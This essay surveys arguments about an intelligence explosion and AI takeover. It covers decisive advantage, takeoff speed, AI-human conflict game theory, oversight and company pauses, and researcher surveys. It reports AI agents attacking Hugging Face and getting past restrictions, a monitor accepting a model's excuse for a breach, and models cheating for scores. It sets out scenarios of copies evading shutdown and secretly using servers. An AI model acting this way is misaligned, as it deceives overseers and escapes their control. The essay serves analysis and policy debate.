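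*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain such an advantage. The paper points out that this view assumes the builder can control the system. If the builder can't, the system has the advantage instead.

### How six months becomes five years

Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. The leader then automates its research and progresses ten times as fast. Six months later, it has made as much progress as it would have made in five years at its old pace, while the follower has just reached the point where the leader sped up. The follower is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in progress has grown from six months to five years at the old pace.

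The table's last column assumes that software efficiency doubles every six months at the normal pace, which is roughly Eth and Davidson's figure for recent years.

| Leader's pace | Normal progress the follower lacks | AI work the leader gets from the same chips, compared with the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 2 times as much |
| 2 times as fast | 1 year | 4 times as much |
| 5 times as fast | 2.5 years | 32 times as much |
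| 10 times as fast | 5 years | about 1,000 times as much |

The gap stops growing once the follower speeds up too, unless the leader's progress keeps accelerating. If software then reached its limits, the follower would catch up six months later. The leader would therefore have only a short time to turn its lead into a more lasting advantage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his *Situational Awareness* series, predicts a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another world war. A misaligned AI system might not share their reluctance,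 but it would still have to turn its research into working equipment.

### Could rivals catch up?

A rival can narrow the gap without repeating all the leader's research. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train models on its products' answers, or steal the file that contains its best model. A stolen model includes every improvement made up to the day of the theft. If the leader progresses ten times as fast as normal and a rival steals its latest model every month, the rival is never more than ten months of normal progress behind. Suppliers can also narrow the gap, since a chip company usually sells its newest products to several competing customers.

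The leader could respond by publishing nothing and keeping its best model for its own research. It might do so for commercial reasons anyway, because research would be the model's most valuable use. A thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen model.

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models whether a lead fades or grows. Here is a simplified version of one part of his model, with invented numbers:

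dx/dt = −0.2x + 0.3z

dz/dt = 0.3x − 0.2z

Here x is the leader's advantage in AI quality and z is its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The terms with −0.2 represent imitation, which on its own would halve x and z in about three and a half years. The terms with 0.3 represent feedback, because wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and better AI spreads further. If x and z start equal, both grow by about 10% a year despite imitation. If the feedback coefficients were 0.1 instead of 0.3, both would shrink by about 10% a year.

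Sytsma ran his full model thousands of times, drawing the inputs from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. He assumes people keep control of their AI.

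In 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, the leader's advantage in AI quality directly helped it improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion. Even then, the gap took about ten years on average to open. This is much slower than in Aschenbrenner's scenario, partly because Sytsma assumes that imitation cancels three-quarters of the leader's speed-up.

### From intelligence to power

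Bostrom's comparison with gorillas is the best-known argument that greater intelligence brings power. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on people.

However, people with brains like ours lived for most of their history without threatening gorillas as a species, and an unarmed person alone in a forest still has no power over a gorilla. Human power came from large numbers of people sharing knowledge and improving their tools over many generations. AI systems wouldn't have to repeat that history, because they learn from what people have already written and can pass on their skills by copying. But people design AI systems, own the buildings they run in and have ways to switch them off, whereas gorillas never had that kind of control over humans.

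Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers even if each was only as capable as a person. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, considers what would happen if such systems worked together to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they might. He calculates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each.

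People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thinks the copies could find others. They might pay, persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Karnofsky's estimate is for around 2036. Forethought's more recent estimate starts about a thousand times lower, at hundreds of thousands of copies, before rising into the millions. Hundreds of thousands of workers would be comparable to a very large company, which couldn't defeat the world's armies. Karnofsky also assumes that the copies cooperate and keep their plans secret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but clumsily, and were soon discovered.

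Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put more weight on the quality of the AI's thinking. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though nobody can say exactly how, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. It might use physics or biology that people don't yet understand. As an illustration, they tell a story in which an AI escapes, obtains money and recruits helpers, but they don't offer it as a forecast.

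MIRI gives some physical reasons to expect a large gap in ability between AI and humans. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. Evolution couldn't easily enlarge the human brain because larger heads need a wider birth canal, which makes walking harder, whereas engineers can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips. But an AI running on fast transistors won't necessarily think fast, and the first human-level systems might work much more slowly than human experts.

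The chess analogy also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A champion with only a king and one pawn would lose to an ordinary player with a full set. An AI system would start without an army, factories or legal authority, so its chances would depend on how much it could acquire before people stopped it.

### What intelligence can't do by itself

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are far more powerful than prehistoric people with similar brains because of better knowledge and tools, and AI is one of those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that an AI system's power would depend largely on what people let it control. They expect people to hand over control slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.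 Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to reorganise their factories around electricity.

Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat autonomy, access and the ability to keep operating as conditions separate from capability, which is a good reason not to infer a system's power from a test score. Slow adoption would make a takeover harder, but it wouldn't rule one out. A company can use its own AI long before the rest of the economy does, as Anthropic has in its research, and systems can take access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did.

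Factories, experiments and energy also impose limits. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. If a rival is only six months behind, it will probably catch up before the leader can finish a new chip factory. Cells take time to grow in a laboratory, and an untested weapon may not work.

A more capable system could reduce these delays by designing better experiments, buying the output of existing factories or getting a thousand times as much work from chips it already had. Some delays would remain, so a lead in software might bring an advantage in hacking or finance within weeks but probably wouldn't produce a new army that quickly. A takeover within months would have to rely mainly on machines and people that already existed.

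In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one project could pull that far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a design that improved itself until it overtook the rest of the world. He pointed out that human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, but the difference was enough to produce science and cities.

Hanson thought ability depends on a vast number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so no single project could improve all of them faster than the rest of the world, whose members trade with and copy one another. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single group kept all the gains.

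AI has developed partly as Hanson expected and partly as Yudkowsky expected. Building a leading model takes enormous amounts of data and money, and several companies have stayed close together, which fits Hanson's view. But a single model can now write, program and do mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view that ability can be quite general. Hanson's argument would also weaken if one company ran more AI researchers than the rest of the world combined, because most of the world's research would then happen inside that company.

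In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether there would be a single system. He described AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or testing a design. Some services would develop new ones, so recursive self-improvement could happen without any system having long-term goals of its own. Without such goals, no single system would have a reason to take power.

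Drexler's proposal could be a safer way to build AI, but companies are also training agents to pursue long tasks because such agents are useful. Separate systems can also combine in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did. So the proposal is more convincing as a design goal than as a prediction.

### Could AI cause human extinction?

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. The researchers tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They analysed how AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change.

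They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. According to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the study's lead author Michael Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved
- human help and enough secrecy to finish
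- the ability to keep going after society collapsed

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development to prevent this, because people value AI's benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. For example, the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million. The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence might use a method the RAND team never considered.

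The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy, because a large German army had already invaded. But the Observatory is right that taking control requires far less than killing everyone does. RAND's conclusion therefore gives some reassurance about rapid extinction, but little about disempowerment.

### Would a misaligned system seize power or trade?

Even a system that could take control might prefer to trade if it would lose a lot by fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, humans and AI systems would probably fight anyway, because they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented payoffs, with the people's first and the AI system's second.

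| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system keeps the peace, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. People therefore do better by attacking, whatever the AI system does. The same is true for the AI system, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had attacked.

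Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades over a long period, which Salib and Goldstein argue would be worth far more than war. Suppose the payoffs repeat every year, and peace brings 3 a year, while a surprise attack brings the attacker 5 in the first year but only 1 a year afterwards, because the other side fights back. After three years, the attacker would have 7, compared with 9 from keeping the peace.

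The calculation changes if the attack leaves the victim unable to fight back. The attacker might then get 5 every year, and it would never do better by keeping the peace. A decisive strategic advantage would put an AI system in this position. Legal rights would do little to restrain it, because the courts could no longer deter it. Property rights might even help it reach that position by letting it build up wealth.

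*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) expresses the AI system's choice as a difference:

Δ = value of confrontation − value of avoiding it

There can be a stable peace, in which people trust the system and it cooperates, only if Δ is below zero. Δ rises if the system expects people to attack, because it then has less to gain from waiting. A credible promise not to shut a system down might therefore make it safer, but people would be giving up one of their main defences. The promise wouldn't help if the system could win easily and gain more by doing so.

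Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about a superintelligence that wants as much as it can get. If there were several, they might treat people better to keep them from moving to a rival. If there were only one, it would benefit from keeping people productive, like a ruler who taxes farmers instead of burning their fields. If it cared only about the short term, people could offer it future goods in return for leaving them alone. Thompson finds that people are worse off in each case than in the one before, but none of the cases requires humanity's destruction.

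All three cases depend on people producing something useful to the superintelligence. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and the superintelligence takes 60. After two years it has 120, more than the 100 it would get by seizing everything once and leaving people to starve. But if machines could produce 1,000 units a year on the same land, it would gain far more by replacing the people with machines than by continuing to collect 60 a year from them. In the fully automated economy that Restrepo describes, where people's work hardly matters, it would have little economic reason to keep them. Even if people survived as taxpayers under a superintelligent autocrat, they would be disempowered.

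### One dominant system or many

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, defining it as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

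His main reason was that a system capable of transforming the world would probably come after one that was slightly worse and already very useful. According to *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), people often conclude from this view that progress would spread among many projects through trade and theft, and that if one project pulled ahead, the others would form coalitions against it.

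Kokotajlo disagreed with that conclusion, arguing from historical cases. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he described a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, an advantage that once required a 30-year lead would require a lead of about four months to three years. But imitation might speed up too, so even a lead of a few months could be hard to keep. Kokotajlo later found an important flaw in one of his key arguments and published an improved version.

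Without a sudden jump, a single system is much less likely to take over before anyone else can respond. People could also study the failures of weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. But people could still lose their influence if AI systems out-competed them, and misaligned systems could do harm that nobody foresaw. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano suggested that many systems might gradually push society towards goals that are easy to measure, or might gain influence and then fail together during a crisis.

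Having many AI systems protects people only if the systems check each other. Cold Takes argues that a balance of power between companies or governments wouldn't help if their AI systems sided with each other against humans. Copies of one model might do this fairly easily, because they share the same training and possibly the same faults. Systems from different developers could have conflicting goals, and some might do better by siding with people. But they might also agree to divide the world's resources among themselves. Competition between AI systems would therefore be a much better safeguard if at least some powerful ones were reliably aligned with people.

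## Would people notice and respond in time?

People usually make a technology safe by using it, watching it fail and changing the design. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight within three months. Britain grounded the fleet. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and pumped water in and out of another Comet's cabin until it burst. They found that repeated changes in pressure had cracked the metal, and engineers built later airliners to withstand those changes.

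The investigation succeeded because the crashes were visible and did limited harm, and because the other Comets stayed on the ground while it went on. The engineers' findings also still applied when the next aircraft flew. The main argument for the sixth premise, that people would not correct course in time, is that a fast transition to superintelligence would remove these advantages.

If each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last, people can learn from the harm it does before a more dangerous one arrives. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement could make the jumps between releases larger, so society never learns from the systems in between. A company's agents might be able to break into one platform in one release and most platforms in the next.

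In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain credits the internet and Wikipedia to the "procrastination principle", the habit of fixing problems as they appear, but he is much less sure of it for AI. He adds that AI systems can change one another's behaviour when they communicate, so testing a single model before release may miss what many models will do together.

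So far, people have had a chance to learn from AI incidents. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, investigators could reconstruct it, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. The question is whether people could still learn and respond in time if everything happened much faster.

### How long people take

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At ten times that pace, an equal improvement would take one week. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. At the faster pace, its next model could have arrived before the company knew what the last one had done.

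The table makes the same comparison for some slower responses.

| What people had to do | How long it took | Progress in that time at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Identify OpenAI's agents as the attackers of Hugging Face | 9 days | 3 months |
| Discover Anthropic's fourth breach | About 7 months | Almost 6 years |
| Publish an independent measurement of Anthropic's acceleration | About 13 months after it began | Almost 11 years |
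| Apply the EU's rules for high-risk AI | Over 6.5 years from the first proposal | Over 65 years |

The last row runs from April 2021, when the European Commission proposed its AI Act, to December 2027, when the first of these rules are due to apply. The EU postponed them to that date in an amendment that The National Law Review described in July 2026. If progress became ten times as fast, a law that took this long would take effect after the change was over, since nobody expects that pace to last six years.

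Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In 2008 the US Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. But the bank failures were public, and the Treasury had a plan. A government facing an intelligence explosion would first have to find out that one was happening, mostly from evidence inside a few companies.

Even those companies may find out late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Benchmark scores are a late signal because researchers have to finish a model before anyone can test it, and by then the work that made it better is months old.

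Outside experts, including METR's team, were surprised too. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The experts did notice within about a year, but only because Anthropic gave METR access.

People could also miss a serious warning among many minor ones. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic. Few of these are known to have caused harm.

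### What 22 researchers want governments to do

The most prominent recent call for governments to prepare is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for research that modern AI depends on, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper commits neither company to anything.

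They call it an intelligence explosion whenever AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less, so one could end well short of superintelligence. They mention tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could carry out research projects that take people months. Like Forethought, they estimate that a single company could eventually run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers.

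A year's AI progress at today's pace might eventually take about five weeks, according to the paper that the Chinese journalist 董 describes in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. The estimate draws on studies of three areas of AI research, which give central estimates of r, the returns to research, between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all AI research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

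How soon progress becomes ten times as fast depends heavily on the starting speed and on where r falls in the range. In the growth equation from earlier, with no duplicated work and a first doubling that lasts six months, it takes about 19 months if r is 1.9 and about four years if r is 1.2. If full automation cut the first doubling to two months, it would take less than 17 months even with r at 1.2.

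Chan and colleagues argue for acting now because legal and technical safeguards take years to build, while an explosion might come with only months of warning. They do not claim that one has begun, and they accept that a shortage of computing power or training data, the length of training runs, or diminishing returns could prevent it. According to 董, they also accept that productivity gains so far have not clearly passed the level needed for runaway progress. Their argument can hold even if an explosion is unlikely, as long as the safeguards are worth the money and effort.

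They want companies to report how much of their AI research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Auditors would work inside the companies, much as US nuclear inspectors do at power stations. Governments could also limit how fast capabilities advance, require companies to keep automated research on isolated networks, and prepare ways to shut down dangerous experiments. They also propose international agreements to slow down, and tools to verify them.

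Reporting is the easiest of these measures to defend, because it costs little and all the others rely on it. A speed limit would be harder to enforce. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company accused of going at twice the legal limit could plausibly deny exceeding it. A regulator would need to agree on a metric beforehand, and companies would then have a reason to do well on it without actually slowing down.

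Human approval of AI research has a similar weakness. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that it remains unclear what would make this approval meaningful. If a company had 2,000 researchers and two million AI systems that could each do the work of one researcher, each person would have to supervise a thousand systems, with about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

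People would therefore have to let AI do most of the checking. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* that Dawn Song, one of the 22 authors and a vice president at Meta, said developers have already reached this point. AI monitors can help, but the one Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 breach accepted the model's excuse.

### Whom the response so far binds

AI companies have already slowed some of their work, but in every case so far they could change their minds.

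| Response in 2026 | What it involves | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks without some of its reinforcement learning | Only OpenAI, and it has ended |
| OpenAI's September pause | No training, testing or tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Only OpenAI, which decides when to resume |
| OpenAI's shelved release | GPT-6.1 Astra does not go on sale in October as planned | Only OpenAI |
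| Anthropic's August pause | Several weeks without its riskier training environments | Only Anthropic |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Employees ask governments for the means to slow automated AI development | Nobody |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Nobody, since it has no legal force |
| Anthropic's November delay | The next model's main training starts at least six weeks late | Only Anthropic |

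Axios reported OpenAI's August pause, the Associated Press reported its September pause, and Reuters reported the shelved release. Anthropic announced its own August pause in a post on its alignment and security work. OpenAI paused both times after its agents got past restrictions. This is trial and error working as it should, and it shows that a company will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. But trial and error would not help if people could not undo the first serious failure.

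Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of the leading US companies signed the letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. The signatories ask for tools that would make it possible to slow down, not for a slowdown now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a September essay, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

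Trump's opposition matters most, because a government, unlike a company, can bind all the companies within its borders. His administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, and the White House accord, which the Associated Press reported on 29 September, follows that approach. If an auditor under the accord found a serious problem, the company could legally ignore the finding.

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but will accept further limits only if the whole industry does. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate its own research.

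Observer reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre, which would test Anthropic among other companies. That minimum is about 0.12% of the $70.7 billion.

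### What Anthropic did when it met its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold in advance for how much acceleration in AI progress should worry the company. Progress reaches that threshold if it is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to continue. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

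On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, the company stated in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not say that its current models met the threshold.

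Zinner defends the use of expectations because a company that waits for benchmark scores will make its safety decisions too late. He is right about the timing, but outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Within two weeks, investors who compared successive versions of a long financial document could have learned more about this than most legislators.

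Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all its critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and examine its models more thoroughly for misalignment. It lists stricter measures for the industry as a whole but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It once promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate but dropped that pledge in February, Semafor reported.

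Even so, Anthropic slowed down alone three weeks later. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the main training of its next model would start in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice when the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, but it is short compared with the years that Chan and colleagues think the safeguards need.

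Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic pune frână lansării modelelor avansate de AI*. This sets a minimum time between generations. If a round of improvement takes ten weeks, two extra weeks slow the cycle by about 17%. If a round took only one week, the wait would triple its length. The rule would therefore slow progress most when progress was fastest, although researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

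A fixed wait of this kind could be a good basis for a law, because an inspector can check a date far more easily than a rate of progress. Amodei now wants legislation that would limit recursive self-improvement and let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Control over internal use is essential because the self-improvement loop can run for many rounds before the public sees a product. A regulator who inspected only products might miss most of the progress until after it had happened.

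People disagree about whether to slow AI development now or only prepare to do so. Fist and Khan want the United States to make a slowdown possible through measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated, because AI could also bring cures and cheap robotic labour. Paul Christiano, who in 2018 expected a slow takeoff, thinks developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters. He gave a series of lectures this November, published in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

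Whether to slow AI development now depends on how much time is left. If full automation of AI research is ten years away, governments can develop ways to slow or stop it while progress continues, and slowing down early would delay medical advances for little gain. If it is two years away, those measures will probably not be ready unless somebody slows down first. Zittrain adds that people might keep the ability to reverse course but not want to use it, because superintelligence would offer so much that giving it up could seem immoral.

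### Can AI speed up safety work too?

If AI made safety research and defence as fast as everything else, people might not need more time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers some evidence for this hope. In February, the company set itself the goal of finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. It built an automated system for the job and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, although it judged the result itself.

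Mathur reports that Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei described this number as representative of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Attackers could use AI to find the same flaws, but a company that searches its own code first can fix them.

A program can check whether an attempt to get round a safeguard or a break-in has worked. It is much harder to score research on whether a model would still behave well if it had real power over people, because nobody can safely give a model that power to find out. Automated research is therefore likely to help least with this part of safety, which is the most important one for the argument that humans might lose control.

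Developers would also have to trust the AI systems that did the research. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He says that penalising the cheating sometimes only makes models cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. An AI safety researcher trained this way might write papers that are convincing but wrong. Ord adds that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system developed after it.

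His broader objection is that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Technical safety research, discussion inside companies and society's ability to understand what is going on might fall behind. 董 recounts an example from biology given by Chan and colleagues. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine.

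Suppose that making a new kind of system safe used to take eight months of experiments and four months of discussion and decisions. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast but the discussion and decisions still take four months, the process takes 4.8 months instead of 12. That would help a lot if AI capabilities kept advancing at today's pace, but if they also advance ten times as fast, they make four years' worth of progress in those 4.8 months.

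Companies can change this imbalance because they decide what their AI systems work on. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, Anthropic's 14-day wait prevents its newest model from helping to build its successor, but still allows it to do safety research. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, those two weeks would yield as much progress as 20 weeks without AI, provided that the model did the work honestly and somebody had time to read the results.

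## How likely do researchers think this outcome is, and what divides them?

Well over a thousand AI researchers have estimated how likely the argument's conclusion is. The latest figures come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth edition of a survey that began in 2016. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, collected their answers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026.

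For one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 edition of the survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

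In the 2023 survey, about two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

The extinction question didn't specify a cause, so someone who answered 10% might have been thinking of a misaligned superintelligence, a slow loss of influence or a war fought with AI weapons. Another question, closer to the second premise, described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29% of those asked thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance and 50% thought it unlikely, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They answered before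 large language models existed, so their views may be badly out of date.

The news site Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller survey in October 2026, asking 103 researchers about AI that improves itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought such AI already existed. Asked whether it could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not plausible at all. But those who found it plausible may still have thought it improbable.

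### AI companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers for their reasons in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They worried mainly that it would make every other danger arrive sooner and that people would not adapt in time.

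Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned a shortage of compute. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of these fifteen thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

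Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched models overcome one objection after another. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers for a separate project that people should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

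Academics have their own pressures. One professor said that people in universities who don't criticise an idea seem uninformed, and a PhD student said that raising an intelligence explosion could make someone look like "a bit of a crackpot". METR's later finding at Anthropic supports the company researchers' view that AI would speed up AI research, but it doesn't show whether growth will become explosive.

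The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view, because the sample was small and not random. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal connections or recommendations.

### When worried people and sceptics compared notes

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, tested whether discussion would bring the two sides closer to agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

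By the end, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

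The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do severe harm and how complete the harm would be.

They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before accepting a dramatic exception. The worried group thought history was a poor guide to what would happen once something more intelligent than people existed. A few weeks of discussing AI is unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

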